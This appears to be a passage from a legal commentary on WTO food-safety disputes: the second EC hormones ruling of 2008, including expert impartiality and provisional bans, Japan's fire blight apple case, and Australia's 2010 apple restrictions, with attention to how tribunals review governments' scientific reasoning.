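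It is uncertain whether Europe would have passed a proper review. It had relevant studies, and at least one of the Panel's own experts took them seriously. Its reasoning was probably the weak point. The committee wrote in one place that evidence of genotoxicity was "building", but the Panel found that the same opinion also claimed genotoxicity had already been "demonstrated explicitly". A tribunal could respect the minority view and still find that the studies supported only the more cautious statement. Europe was willing to accept so little risk that even the cautious statement might have been enough to warrant a ban. Later rulings on Australia's apple restrictions reviewed a government's reasoning more strictly.

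### One contributing cause is enough

Europe argued that the Panel had demanded too specific an assessment, but the Appellate Body agreed with the Panel on the requirement itself, which was that Europe evaluate whether oestradiol residues in the meat of treated cattle could cause harm. As in 1998, evidence that oestrogens in general can cause cancer was not enough.

The Appellate Body did make the requirement easier to meet. Europe had to evaluate whether there was a causal connection between eating the meat and the possibility of harm, but it did not have to prove a direct causal relationship. It could show that the residues were one of the factors contributing to the possible harm. According to the WTO report, when several factors may contribute to a risk, a government does not have to work out how much each one contributes. This matters for a substance like oestradiol, because it also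 comes from eggs, milk and people's own bodies, and no doctor could tell which source had caused a particular tumour.

Europe also feared that the Panel expected it to test the meat on people. The Appellate Body found no such demand in the Panel's report, and said that deliberately exposing people to a possibly toxic substance would be unethical. A government can experiment on animals and extrapolate the results to humans. It may also describe the risk in words instead of numbers, but it must give some indication that the harm could really happen.

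These findings largely answer the objection by Sykes and Gruszczynski about one-in-a-million harms. A government can combine residue measurements with studies of cells or animals and argue that the residues add to a possible cause of cancer. Dr Lucier's estimate from the first case might still fail, because he had no residue studies to support it.

### Misuse on farms

In 1998 Europe had lacked evidence on misuse of the hormones. This time the committee had examined misplaced implants, black-market drugs and implants used in animals for which regulators had not approved them. In 2002 it reported that such practices could raise levels of oestradiol and related substances in meat to between two and several hundred times those in untreated meat. Dr Guttenplan thought harm unlikely if farmers followed good veterinary practice, but said the potential for harm might be significant if they did not.

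The Panel did not consider this evidence when it decided whether the permanent ban complied with Article 5.1. It reasoned that higher residues would matter only if Europe had first evaluated whether residues could cause harm. The Appellate Body thought this premature, because a Panel cannot decide whether a government has properly evaluated residues before considering how large they might be. The United States and Canada replied that farmers have no economic incentive to give cattle too much hormone. This may be true, but the Panel had not examined that argument, so the argument could not justify its reasoning.

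### Two experts who had helped write the rival assessment

Europe also objected to two of the experts. Dr Boisseau had served on JECFA from 1987 to 2002 and Dr Boobis from 1997 to 2006. When JECFA reassessed oestradiol and the other two natural hormones in 1999, Dr Boisseau was the chairman and Dr Boobis was one of two joint rapporteurs. The European committee had rejected JECFA's approach, and Europe argued that JECFA's evaluations had serious limitations and relied partly on outdated data. The Panel then asked these two scientists whether Europe's assessment was adequate.

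They also answered more of the Panel's questions than its other experts did. The Panel put 62 written questions to its six experts, of which Dr Boisseau answered 59 and Dr Boobis 45. Dr Boisseau said, for instance, that Europe could demonstrate harm by showing that the safe daily intakes set by JECFA were not cautious enough, or that people who ate treated meat would exceed them. This made JECFA's method the standard for judging Europe's assessment, even though Europe had rejected that method.

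The Panel said it chose the two experts because it wanted advisers who knew JECFA's work well. It pointed out that JECFA reaches its conclusions by consensus, so no conclusion belongs to any one member, and that scientists are used to reviewing work that contradicts their own. The Appellate Body accepted that both men were highly qualified and that experts may hold strong views, but it expected people who had joined in a consensus to identify with it. In its view, anyone in their position would naturally compare the two assessments and favour the one they had worked on. It found that consulting them had infringed Europe's right to a fair procedure and compromised the Panel's independence.

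The Appellate Body objected only to the direct part that Dr Boobis and Dr Boisseau had played in JECFA's assessments, which were at the heart of the dispute. It rejected Europe's complaints about Dr Boobis's funding from pharmaceutical companies and about a statement on hormones that Dr Boisseau had made in the French Senate. It also noted that the Panel had not confined the two men to explaining JECFA's work, which suggests that a more limited role might have been acceptable.

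According to the WTO (2008) news item on the ruling's adoption, Canada and the United States complained that this would seriously limit the number of internationally recognised scientists whom panels could consult. Their complaint had some basis, because the Panel had found only six available experts with extensive knowledge of risk analysis, and at least one party had objected to each of them. The Appellate Body had acknowledged these practical difficulties but held that they did not override the duty to be fair.

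This protection is important to a government that relies on minority science, because the official assessment usually represents the majority view and the field's most eminent scientists have often helped to write it. If a Panel could appoint those scientists to judge the minority's criticism, the government would have little chance of a neutral hearing. The Appellate Body's 2008 finding was a change from 1998, when it found nothing wrong with the first Panel's choice of experts even though one of them had been a rapporteur for the same international committee.

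### The ban was neither upheld nor condemned

The Appellate Body reversed the Panel's finding that the permanent ban violated Article 5.1, but did not decide whether the ban complied. The Appellate Body can sometimes complete a Panel's analysis if the Panel has established enough facts or the parties agree on them. Here the facts were highly contested and the Panel's analysis had too many flaws. The Appellate Body cannot send a case back to a Panel, so the question remained unresolved. It did the same for the five provisional bans.

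The Appellate Body set out the four steps a tribunal should use to judge a ban based on minority science, but no tribunal ever applied them to this ban. The case is therefore not an example of such a ban winning at the WTO.

Europe also lost the claim it had brought, because the Appellate Body reversed the Panel's finding that the United States and Canada broke the WTO's procedural rules by continuing their sanctions after the new directive. The 1998 ruling stayed in force because nobody had established that Europe now complied with it, so the sanctions could continue. The Appellate Body recommended that the parties start compliance proceedings without delay.

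The ruling also clarified who would have to prove what in such proceedings. The Panel had presumed that Europe had complied in good faith, but the Appellate Body held that this presumption was not enough. A government that has lost once must describe its new measure clearly and explain how the measure corrects the earlier faults. A government that returns with better science must therefore give this explanation before the other side has to answer.

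### Reactions and settlement

WTO members adopted the ruling on 14 November 2008. According to the WTO news item, Europe called it one of the most important the Appellate Body had ever given, and thought it made protecting health easier for governments when the science is uncertain or controversial. Europe was disappointed that the sanctions remained lawful, and said the Panel had repeated errors the Appellate Body corrected in 1998.

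The United States and Canada welcomed the finding that their sanctions had not broken the procedural rules, but regretted that so much time and money had produced no answer about the ban. They thought the Appellate Body had weakened the treaty's safeguards against disguised trade barriers and health measures that lack scientific justification. They also denied that the Appellate Body had the power to recommend new proceedings unless it first found that a measure broke the rules.

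The EU requested consultations on compliance in December 2008, but they never led to a Panel ruling. Instead, the EU and the United States settled the dispute through a memorandum of understanding in May 2009. The EU kept its ban and opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle not given growth hormones. The quota began at 20,000 tonnes a year and later rose to 45,000. The United States reduced its retaliatory duties and ended them in 2011, and Canada reached a similar agreement with the EU that year. Other beef exporters filled much of the quota, so in 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes for American producers, to be phased in over seven years.

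Europe kept a ban that it had never successfully defended at the WTO. But it first endured more than a decade of sanctions, and it had a large beef market to which it could offer access in return for a settlement. A smaller country might not have been able to keep its ban.

### Should tribunals review only the procedure?

Some critics think tribunals should not judge the science at all. A tribunal could instead check whether a government had commissioned a competent assessment, considered contrary evidence, published its reasons and planned a review.

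The Panel's conduct in this case is good evidence for that position. The Panel quoted the correct standard of review from the 1998 ruling, acknowledged that governments may rely on minority views, and said that it was not doing its own risk assessment. It still chose between the scientific opinions. If a panel can know the rule and still break it, the four steps may not prevent a later panel from doing the same, especially since checking whether evidence "sufficiently" supports a conclusion requires some judgment about the evidence.

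However, the treaty forbids governments to maintain a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", and reviewing procedure alone cannot show whether the evidence is sufficient. A government could appoint eminent scientists, hold public consultations, and still announce a conclusion that none of its studies supports. Purely procedural review would also come close to the total deference that the Appellate Body rejected in 1998.

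A tribunal concerned mainly with proper procedure would not always favour the cautious government. Europe banned the hormones first and commissioned the 17 studies years later, after losing a case, and such a tribunal might have held that against it. Under the four steps, the timing of the studies matters less than whether they support the ban.

Europe proposed an intermediate test, asking the Appellate Body to check only for "any reasonable scientific basis", but the United States and Canada objected that this was too lenient. Australia, a third party, proposed another, with "considerable deference" and a test of whether the assessment was an objective and credible view from a qualified and respected source. The Appellate Body's test is close to Australia's, but adds an explicit check on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a tribunal can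 catch a government that misreads its own studies without deciding which school of science is better.

### Is the treaty mainly about discrimination?

In *Continued Suspense* (2010), the economist Bernard Hoekman and the legal scholar Joel Trachtman drew the broader conclusion from the ruling that the SPS Agreement is mainly about discrimination, meaning governments' use of health rules to favour their own producers.

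This has some merit. If a respectable minority view can support a ban, most governments that sincerely fear a product can find some scientific support, and the bans that fail will more often be those with a hidden commercial purpose. The European ban applied to European and foreign farmers alike, so it was a poor target for a treaty against protectionism. On this reading, requiring scientific support mainly helps tribunals detect bans whose stated purpose is an excuse.

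The first hormones case is the best evidence against the reading. In 1998 the Appellate Body reversed the Panel's finding that Europe had set inconsistent levels of protection that led to discrimination or a disguised trade barrier. It still ruled against the ban, solely because Europe had no adequate risk assessment. The treaty also prohibits discrimination in separate articles, so a demanding scientific rule would hardly be necessary unless it had a purpose of its own.

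The 2008 ruling did not change this. None of the four steps concerns whether a measure favours domestic producers, so a government could treat all producers equally and still fail because its source is not respectable or its studies do not support its conclusion. Hoekman and Trachtman may be right about why governments wanted the treaty, but a government defending a ban would be unwise to rely on equal treatment alone.

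## The provisional hormone bans: when the evidence is too thin to assess a risk

The four-step test applies to bans that rest on a completed risk assessment. Europe claimed that it had one for oestradiol but that none was yet possible for the other five hormones. Its scientific committee had concluded in 1999 that the information on testosterone, progesterone, trenbolone, zeranol and MGA was inadequate for a full assessment, and that it could not say whether these hormones were safe. Europe therefore banned them provisionally under Article 5.7, which it had declined to rely on in the first case.

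The committee did have some grounds for concern. In experiments it reviewed in 2002, the three synthetic hormones easily crossed the placenta of pregnant rabbits and affected the foetus to varying degrees. Zeranol and trenbolone had only very weak effects on DNA, but the body seemed to break them down in more complex ways than scientists had assumed. For testosterone and progesterone, the committee had no new data relevant to beef.

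### The four conditions

According to the WTO report on the second hormones case, a government must meet the first two conditions to adopt a provisional measure and the other two to keep it.

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the available pertinent information. There must be some evidence of a possible risk, and the measure must have a rational and objective relationship to it.
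3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment. It should be able to say what is missing and how it plans to find out, but it does not have to guarantee results.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period, which depends partly on how hard the missing information is to obtain.

In an emergency, a tribunal judges the research and the review in the light of the urgency.

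The conditions come from an earlier dispute about Japanese fruit imports, described by the legal scholars Mercurio and Shao (2010) in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*. To keep out the codling moth, Japan made exporters test their quarantine treatment separately on each variety of a fruit, even if it had already worked on another. The Panel was willing to assume that the evidence was insufficient, but Japan still lost because it had not looked for the missing evidence or reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time.

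A government that fails any one condition loses the protection of Article 5.7. Mercurio and Shao, following the legal scholar Andrew Lang, find this illogical. If a government has too little evidence for a risk assessment and then neglects its research, it becomes subject to Article 5.1, which requires the assessment it cannot make. Lang would treat research and review as separate duties, so that neglecting them would not make the protective measure itself unlawful. That would be fairer to people who face a real danger, but in 2008 the Appellate Body still called research and review conditions for keeping the measure.

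### Fire blight and the meaning of "insufficient"

The Appellate Body defined insufficient evidence in 2003, in *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples*. The case concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease that wind, rain, insects and birds carry to the flowers of apple trees and other plants. Scientists first reported it in New York State in 1793, and it later spread to New Zealand, Britain and much of the rest of Europe. The United States accepted, for the purposes of the case, that Japan was free of the disease.

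Japan wanted to stay free of fire blight. In *Japan*, the economist Neven and the legal scholar Weiler list nine requirements the country imposed on American apples. Growers could export only from designated areas of Oregon and Washington, and inspectors had to check each orchard three times a year. If they found fire blight within 500 metres of an orchard, Japan refused that orchard's apples. Packers also had to treat the fruit with chlorine.

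The United States replied that it exported only mature apples without symptoms, and that these could not spread fire blight. The Panel's experts had a large amount of good evidence that the risk of apples transmitting the disease was negligible, and they had grown more confident in that evidence over the years.

The Appellate Body rejected Japan's argument that Article 5.7 should also apply where plenty of evidence exists but does not resolve a government's concerns. It held that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, in either quantitative or qualitative terms, and that insufficiency and scientific uncertainty are "not interchangeable".

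A weather forecast of a 40% chance of rain is uncertain, but it is complete. If the instruments are broken, the forecaster cannot give a percentage, or can give only one that nobody should trust. Article 5.7 covers situations like the second, where the evidence is insufficient to assess the risk. It can apply even when there are many studies, because they may be too unreliable to support an assessment.

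Japan also lost under Article 5.1, because its risk assessment had considered many possible sources of fire blight together without properly evaluating the probability that apples would bring the disease in. A government therefore cannot use Article 5.7 to make up for a poor assessment if the evidence would have allowed a good one.

Neven and Weiler think the Appellate Body dismissed Japan's case for precaution too easily. They distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where competing theories imply different probabilities. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. A government may also be more wary of dangers whose odds it does not know. Nobody had established how fire blight crossed the oceans, and Neven and Weiler suggest that a broader notion of precaution might let a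 country invoke Article 5.7 until this is known.

This worry about fire blight is reasonable, but it is weaker when applied to apples, because the bacterium could have travelled on something else and the experts had studied mature fruit. Japan would have needed a reason to think that the unexplained crossings made those studies unreliable.

### How one respected view can make evidence insufficient

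In the hormones case, Europe argued that if a respectable minority of scientists can support a lasting ban, such a minority should also be able to show that the evidence is insufficient. Canada replied that a government that can rely on a respectable minority view already has enough evidence for a risk assessment, so it should use Article 5.1.

The Appellate Body agreed with Canada that controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient, because a government can often assess a risk even when scientists disagree about it. But it held, in paragraph 677, that a single qualified and respected view may be enough for a provisional measure. The view must cast doubt on the relationship between the evidence and the conclusions about risk, to the point that a sufficiently objective assessment is no longer possible.

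Suppose ten studies find a food additive harmless and one respected toxicologist finds that it causes tumours. A government could base a risk assessment on the toxicologist's work and defend a lasting ban. Now suppose the dissenter is instead a chemist who shows that the blood test used in all ten studies misses most of the additive. The chemist has not found harm, but the studies no longer show that the additive is safe.

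Canada's argument works for the toxicologist but not for the chemist, whose finding undermines the old assessment without providing a new one. Still, that finding alone would not justify a provisional ban, because the second condition also requires some evidence that the additive may be dangerous. The Appellate Body said that even a provisional measure is unwarranted where no pertinent information indicates a risk.

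### The "critical mass" requirement

The Panel had set a much higher threshold. JECFA, the international expert committee, had already assessed all five hormones, so the Panel inferred that the evidence had once been sufficient. Both sides accepted that sufficient evidence can become insufficient, for example if new data reveal harm at lower doses. But the Panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence that cast doubt on the "fundamental precepts" of earlier knowledge.

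The United States defended this test because scientists had studied the hormones intensively for decades, and because Europe itself had argued in the first case that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment. Canada said that the test did not require a particular amount of evidence and that even one study might meet it. A high threshold also has a practical advantage, because research never stops and a low threshold would let a government reopen almost any settled question by citing a recent paper.

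Europe objected that the quality of evidence matters more than the quantity, and that the test left no room for provisional measures because the evidence would go straight from insufficient to complete. Mercurio and Shao similarly wonder why a government with a critical mass of evidence against the old science would ever need Article 5.7. Their question overlooks cases like the chemist's, where the evidence is strong enough to discredit an assessment but not to support a new one. The Panel had said that it did not require enough evidence for a new assessment.

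The Appellate Body nevertheless reversed the requirement. It described scientific change as a spectrum, from small advances to a rare "paradigm shift" that transforms a field. Small advances do not make evidence insufficient, and neither does the mere possibility of more research. But the Panel's wording could be read as requiring a paradigm shift, and the Appellate Body found that "too inflexible". New evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment.

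A tribunal could still set the threshold almost anywhere between a marginal advance and a paradigm shift.

### The study of children's hormone levels

The Appellate Body's main example was a 1994 study by Klein and colleagues. They had developed a test for oestradiol 100 times more sensitive than the usual one, and with it they found much lower levels in children before puberty than earlier tests had shown. JECFA had relied on the older measurements. If children naturally have less of the hormone, the same residue in beef is larger relative to what their bodies make.

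Dr Sippell, one of the Panel's experts, called such methods a "quantum leap" and thought the available data insufficient. Dr De Brabander said he could not call JECFA's data bad, but that nobody would know they were good until someone checked them with modern methods. Even Dr Boobis, who questioned whether the new test was valid, accepted that levels in boys were probably lower than scientists had thought, though not as low as Klein had reported.

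The Panel dismissed the study because nobody had yet validated the test and because it measured only oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones under the provisional ban. The second reason is stronger, but the European committee had relied partly on uncertainty about children's natural hormone levels when it concluded that it could not set a safe threshold for any of the six hormones. The Appellate Body said the Panel should have explored whether the study was relevant to the other five. It also said the Panel had applied too high a standard, whether or not the Panel found the study persuasive.

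A gap in the evidence matters less when the official assessment has already allowed for it with a cautious assumption. Europe also pointed to poor data on how much of each hormone the body absorbs from meat. JECFA had assumed that the body absorbs all of it, so better data could only have lowered its estimate of exposure. A government that claims insufficient evidence should therefore check whether the assessment already makes such an assumption.

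### International standards and the chosen level of protection

Codex, the international food standards body, had adopted standards for four of the five hormones, all except MGA. Under the SPS Agreement, a measure that conforms to such a standard is presumed to comply with the treaty. The Panel inferred that the evidence behind the standards was sufficient and used JECFA's assessments as its benchmark.

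The Appellate Body held that JECFA's work was useful but not conclusive evidence that an assessment was possible. The presumption protects governments that follow a standard and does not count against those that choose a higher level of protection. Article 5.7 also lists information from international organisations among the possible grounds for a provisional measure, so an international assessment can hardly rule out such a measure.

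This matters to a government that disagrees with an official body. In 2006, a Panel ruled that several EU countries could not use Article 5.7 to justify bans on genetically modified crops that EU-level scientists had found safe, because the EU-level assessments showed that the evidence was sufficient. Mercurio and Shao consider the 2008 ruling a reversal of that approach.

The Panel had also said that a government's chosen level of protection is irrelevant to whether the evidence is sufficient, because how much risk people are willing to accept does not affect how much risk there is. The Appellate Body thought this too rigid. A government that accepts almost no risk may need to study things that the international body did not, such as effects on an especially sensitive group. Evidence that is adequate for a more tolerant country may then be inadequate for that government.

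But a government's choice of how much risk to accept cannot decide in advance whether the evidence is sufficient. The Appellate Body insisted that this judgment must remain a "rigorous and objective process". Otherwise a government could declare that it accepts no risk and then call any amount of evidence insufficient.

### Lasting or temporary: can a government switch?

The sufficiency of the evidence determines which article applies, and the two articles bring different duties.

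| | Lasting measure (Article 5.1) | Temporary measure (Article 5.7) |
|---|---|---|
| State of the evidence | Allows an adequate risk assessment | Does not allow one |
| Support the government needs | A risk assessment that sufficiently warrants the measure | Available pertinent information that indicates a possible risk |
| What a minority view can do | Provide the scientific basis for finding a risk | Show that the existing evidence no longer supports an objective conclusion |
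| Continuing duties | Not to maintain the measure without sufficient scientific evidence | To seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable period |

Some measures fit neither article. If the evidence allows an assessment but the assessment does not confirm the risk, the government cannot rely on Article 5.1. It also cannot call the evidence insufficient just because it dislikes the result.

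A government can use both articles at once for different substances. A single European directive imposed a lasting ban on oestradiol and temporary bans on five other hormones. A government can also replace a lasting ban with a temporary one, as Europe did for those five hormones after losing in 1998. The Appellate Body did not object to the change, but it required Europe to explain how the new ban corrected the fault in the old one. Europe had to identify the gaps in the evidence that prevented an objective assessment, and the Panel was entitled to consider only those gaps.

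This move always looks a little suspicious, because the government has already banned the product and is now looking for another justification. Europe also had to explain why evidence it had once called sufficient no longer was. The best answer is a specific development, such as a more sensitive test, that occurred or became known after the first assessment.

Under the treaty, governments are expected to move from a temporary measure to a lasting one. The Appellate Body said that insufficiency of evidence is "not a perennial state", and once a government has the missing evidence, it must either base the measure on a risk assessment or give it up. Japan tried something similar after it lost the dispute over apples. It commissioned new studies, which indicated that mature apples could contain the bacteria and that flies could carry the disease from them, and it wrote a new risk assessment.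 A second Panel rejected this in 2005 because the studies had little basis in natural, as opposed to laboratory, conditions. Mercurio and Shao question whether that Panel went too far by judging the science afresh.

### No ruling on the five hormones

As with oestradiol, the Appellate Body reversed the Panel's finding but did not decide whether the bans complied. The Panel had stopped at the first condition, so no tribunal decided whether Europe had enough pertinent information, was still looking for more, or had reviewed the bans in time.

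Europe's case was probably stronger for some of the hormones than for others. Its own committee had found no evidence that progesterone or testosterone damages DNA, and Dr Guttenplan, who had supported Europe on oestradiol, thought the evidence on progesterone was sufficient for a risk assessment. JECFA's assessment of MGA also seemed sound to him. On trenbolone, he first said that nobody could set an accurate safe daily intake, but later explained that an assessment was still possible, though less accurate. Under the 2003 definition, that makes the evidence on trenbolone uncertain but not insufficient.

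Europe had a more promising case on zeranol. In laboratory cultures, zeranol transformed human breast cells about as efficiently as oestradiol did. Dr Guttenplan thought scientists should test it further, but he warned that nobody could extrapolate from those cells to people who eat treated meat. A tribunal might have accepted this evidence as a reason for a temporary ban while Europe ran the tests, but it would then have had to ask whether Europe was running them.

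## Australia's apple restrictions (2010): sound science, unsupported reasoning

The Appellate Body used its four-step test again in November 2010, in a dispute between New Zealand and Australia over apples. Australia lost because its risk assessors had drawn conclusions that the scientific work they used did not support. Neither side had asked the Appellate Body to rule on the quality of that work.

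### Ninety years without New Zealand apples

Australia closed its market to New Zealand apples after fire blight, the bacterial disease that Japan had also tried to keep out, broke out in Auckland in the early 1920s. The economist Schropp (2012), in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*, describes three unsuccessful requests by New Zealand to reopen the market, in 1986, 1989 and 1995. After a fourth request in 1999, Australia began an import risk analysis and produced three drafts before publishing the final version in November 2006.

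The analysis allowed imports only under strict conditions. New Zealand challenged 17 requirements, according to the WTO's appeal report, *Australia* (2010). Eight concerned fire blight, five concerned a fungus called European canker, and one concerned the apple leafcurling midge, an insect whose larvae feed on apple leaves. The other three applied to all these pests. To guard against fire blight, growers had to pick apples from orchards without symptoms and disinfect the fruit. To guard against the midge, exporters had to have 3,000 apples from each lot inspected or fumigate every lot. According to Schropp, the measures were so strict and expensive that New Zealand would not agree to the operating procedures for them, so the ban continued in practice.

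New Zealand obtained a Panel in 2008. The two governments settled their dispute over one of the 17 requirements, and in August 2010 the Panel ruled against the other 16. Australia accepted the findings on canker but appealed those on fire blight and the midge.

### How Australia calculated the risk

Australia called its method semi-quantitative. It put numbers on the chance that a pest would arrive and spread, described the likely damage in words, and used a table to combine the two. For fire blight, it estimated that chance in four stages.

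1. **Importation.** The analysts divided an apple's journey from the orchard to Australia into eight steps, such as picking and packing, and gave each step a probability. They combined the steps into ten scenarios and added up the results. They concluded that 3.9% of imported apples would carry the bacterium.
2. **Proximity.** They estimated how often these apples would come near a plant that could catch the disease, for 20 combinations of handlers and plants.
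3. **Exposure.** They estimated the chance that the bacterium would pass from one apple to a plant. They put this between zero and one in a million, and treated every value in that range as equally likely.
4. **Establishment and spread.** They estimated whether the disease would take hold and travel further.

A computer program combined these figures with the expected volume of trade, most likely 150 million apples a year. Schropp gives the result as a yearly probability between 0.0087 and 0.18, with a median of 0.044, or about one chance in 23. This likelihood counted as "very low" on Australia's scale. The analysts rated the consequences "high", which made the overall risk "low" under their table. But Australia's chosen level of protection was to reduce risk "to a very low level, but not to zero", so a low risk was one category too high.

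Under the same table, rating the consequences "moderate" would have made the risk "very low", and New Zealand apples could have entered Australia without special measures. The likelihood would have had to fall much further, to below one in a thousand a year, to change the result.

### What the Panel found wrong

The clearest fault was in the first importation step, where Australia put the likelihood that the fire blight bacterium was present in a source orchard at 100%. New Zealand called this a significant overestimate that came from misreading the scientific literature. IELP Blog's *Australia to Appeal the Apples Panel Report* (2010) reproduces the Panel's finding that the evidence Australia itself relied on did not sufficiently support the figure. The Panel therefore did not have to choose between competing views in plant pathology.

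The Panel made the same finding about three other steps: whether fruit from an infected orchard is itself infected, whether clean fruit picks up the bacterium during picking and transport, and whether it does so in the packing house. Australia had given no separate justification for its total of 3.9%, so when the Panel rejected some of the steps, the total failed too. On two steps, however, the Panel found that New Zealand had not made even a prima facie case.

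A less obvious fault was Australia's use of a probability range of zero to one in a million for "negligible" events, meaning those that would almost certainly not occur. According to Third World Network, New Zealand objected that the top of the range was too high, that Australia should not have treated all values in it as equally likely, and that Australia had overestimated the volume of trade.

The choice of upper limit largely determined the result. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is one in two million. Australia expected 3.9% of 150 million apples, or nearly six million, to carry the bacterium. At the average value, about three of them would pass it to a plant every year, before allowing for the distance to the nearest plant. If the true chance were a thousand times smaller, which would still be within the range, a transfer would happen about once in 340 years.

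The Panel found that this choice of range was not coherent and objective, and that flaws in the method had magnified the risk. Dr Deckers, one of the Panel's fire blight experts, had been more sympathetic and called the exposure range "very low" and thus "true". His description is fair for a single apple but is little help in judging the risk from six million.

The Panel also thought Australia had overstated the damage that fire blight would do. This finding could have mattered more than the others, because lowering the rating of the consequences by just one category would have made the restrictions unnecessary.

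Australia worked with two estimates of how many imported apples would be infested with the midge. Its own was 4.1%, and data from New Zealand implied 0.13%, about thirty times less. Both led to a "low" risk in the final table. The Panel found that Australia had not properly considered several facts about the insect, including how many cocoons contain a live midge. Adults also live only briefly and emerge over a long period, so few would find a mate.

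### The split between science and reasoning

On appeal, Australia argued that the Panel had examined its analysis too closely. It said the Panel should have applied only the 2008 test for the underlying science to Australia's conclusions at each step, which was whether they fell within a range scientists could consider legitimate. It also argued that the stricter requirement of objective and coherent reasoning applied only to the conclusion "ultimately reached".

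In its submission to the Appellate Body, New Zealand objected that Australia wanted to rewrite the test (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2010). It said Australia's arguments for doing so were "designed to shelter" the analysis from effective review.

In paragraphs 215 to 231, the Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It distinguished the scientific evidence a government relies on from the conclusions it draws from that evidence. The studies of fire blight and the midge were evidence and only had to be legitimate science. Everything Australia's analysts inferred from those studies was reasoning, which the evidence had to support sufficiently. The Appellate Body explained that panels are not well suited to doing scientific research but must be able to check whether a conclusion rests on the research cited for it.

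Suppose a study finds bacteria on some apples from badly infected orchards. A Panel may not dismiss the study only because most plant scientists doubt its conclusion. But if a regulator cites the study to show that every orchard in the country is infected, the Panel may find that it does not support that claim.

The Appellate Body saw no basis for exempting intermediate conclusions from review. A Panel cannot judge a final conclusion without knowing how the government reached it. In this case all of the reasoning was in the individual steps, so the Panel would have had "virtually no basis" for reviewing the analysis if it had ignored them. The Appellate Body added that it had not meant its 2008 test to be followed mechanically, step by step, and that the right approach depends partly on how a government has structured its assessment. A detailed numerical model thus gives a complainant more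 points to challenge. This could tempt governments to write vaguer assessments, although for pests the treaty still requires an evaluation of likelihood.

Australia did not rely on a minority view, so the case did not test the protection for minority science. The Appellate Body said that checking whether the science is legitimate and comes from a respected source may matter most when a government relies on such a view. That government would still have to justify its intermediate conclusions.

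### Did the faults matter?

Australia also complained that the Panel had not considered whether the faults were serious enough to undermine the whole analysis. The Panel in an earlier dispute about Canadian salmon had accepted an Australian risk assessment despite some flaws because it had reasonable confidence in the assessment as a whole. The Appellate Body replied that the salmon Panel had not set a general standard. It found that a Panel does not have to show that each fault would undermine the analysis on its own, and that the faults in the apple analysis were serious enough when taken together.

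Australia had a point, since an overestimate that left the final category unchanged would have made no difference to the restrictions. But to check whether the category would have changed, the Panel would have had to put better numbers into the model, which would have meant doing its own risk assessment. Weighing the faults together avoids this problem, though the losing government does not learn which corrections would be enough.

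Australia also complained that the Panel had ignored testimony in its favour. It had more reason to hope for success here, because the Appellate Body had faulted the hormones Panel for this in 2008. Dr Deckers had said at the hearing that he did not feel there was an exaggeration in the importation steps, but he had called three of them overestimated in his written answers. The Appellate Body thought his oral remark was at best ambiguous. It also noted that ignoring testimony had been only one of the hormones Panel's errors.

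### Why expert judgement got no special treatment

Many of the disputed numbers came from the judgement of Australia's own experts. Australia said it used expert judgement where evidence was limited or a biological process varied widely in nature. It argued that such judgement deserved the same latitude as published science. It also read the words "as appropriate to the circumstances" in Article 5.1 as allowing more flexibility when evidence is scarce.

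In paragraphs 232 to 241, the Appellate Body treated the experts' judgements as part of Australia's reasoning, so they needed support in the available evidence like any other conclusion. Australia's argument has some appeal, because regulators have to estimate values that the literature doesn't supply, but uncertainty did not excuse Australia from doing the assessment properly. If it had thought the evidence insufficient for an assessment, it could have taken a provisional measure under Article 5.7. Instead it carried out an assessment with numerical probabilities, which suggested that it had some confidence in the evidence.

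The Appellate Body faulted Australia's team for repeatedly using expert judgement even where scientific evidence was available, without explaining why. It did not object to expert judgement itself. The Panel had also found little information on how the team turned its long discussions of each factor into numbers. Australia answered that international guidelines on pest risk required it only to identify where it had used judgement. The Appellate Body read those guidelines as calling for documentation of the whole process, including how the experts reached their judgements.

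This seems right, because otherwise a government could protect any unsupported number by calling it a judgement. Oddly, though, an estimate may count as evidence if scientists publish it in a journal, but counts as reasoning and receives closer scrutiny if the same scientists first make it in a government's assessment. Governments therefore have good reason to ask their experts to set out their methods and grounds in separate studies first, though a Panel would still check whether those studies were rigorous.

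### Less restrictive alternatives

Panels review measures even more closely under Article 5.6, which prohibits measures that restrict trade more than necessary. New Zealand proposed, for example, that Australia address fire blight only by limiting imports to mature apples without symptoms. When the Panel considered such alternatives, it repeatedly warned itself against de novo review. The Appellate Body called this caution "misplaced" in a passage quoted in IELP Blog's *Australia* (2010).

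Under Article 5.1, a Panel reviews the quality of the government's risk assessment. Under Article 5.6, which concerns whether the government could have used a less restrictive measure, the Panel must decide for itself whether the alternative would achieve the chosen level of protection. The Panel had to do this even though Australia's analysis had already considered the alternatives that New Zealand proposed.

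A government that relies on minority science therefore faces a serious danger. Its ban might survive under Article 5.1 because respected dissenters support it, and then fail under Article 5.6 because the Panel finds the majority more convincing on whether a milder measure would be enough. Schropp suggests that a Panel should judge alternatives within the framework of the government's original assessment, which would give the minority view some protection under Article 5.6 too. But if that framework is faulty, as Australia's was, it is a poor standard for judging alternatives.

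A claim under Article 5.6 is hard to win, as New Zealand found. The Appellate Body reversed the Panel's finding on fire blight and the midge because the Panel had not done the analysis properly. It then tried to complete the analysis itself but could not. New Zealand therefore won its challenge to Australia's reasoning, but got no final ruling that its alternative measures for these two pests were good enough.

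### Did the ruling take back the deference of 2008?

Gruszczynski reads the case law as setting two standards, a deferential one for the science and a stricter one for the government's reasoning. In his view, the deference of 2008 survives but covers less than governments might have hoped. The best reply is that the 2008 test already contained this split. Also, even under the stricter standard, a Panel does not decide whether a conclusion is right. That limit may matter little in practice, because a Panel that scrutinizes every step of a method comes close to reviewing the substance.

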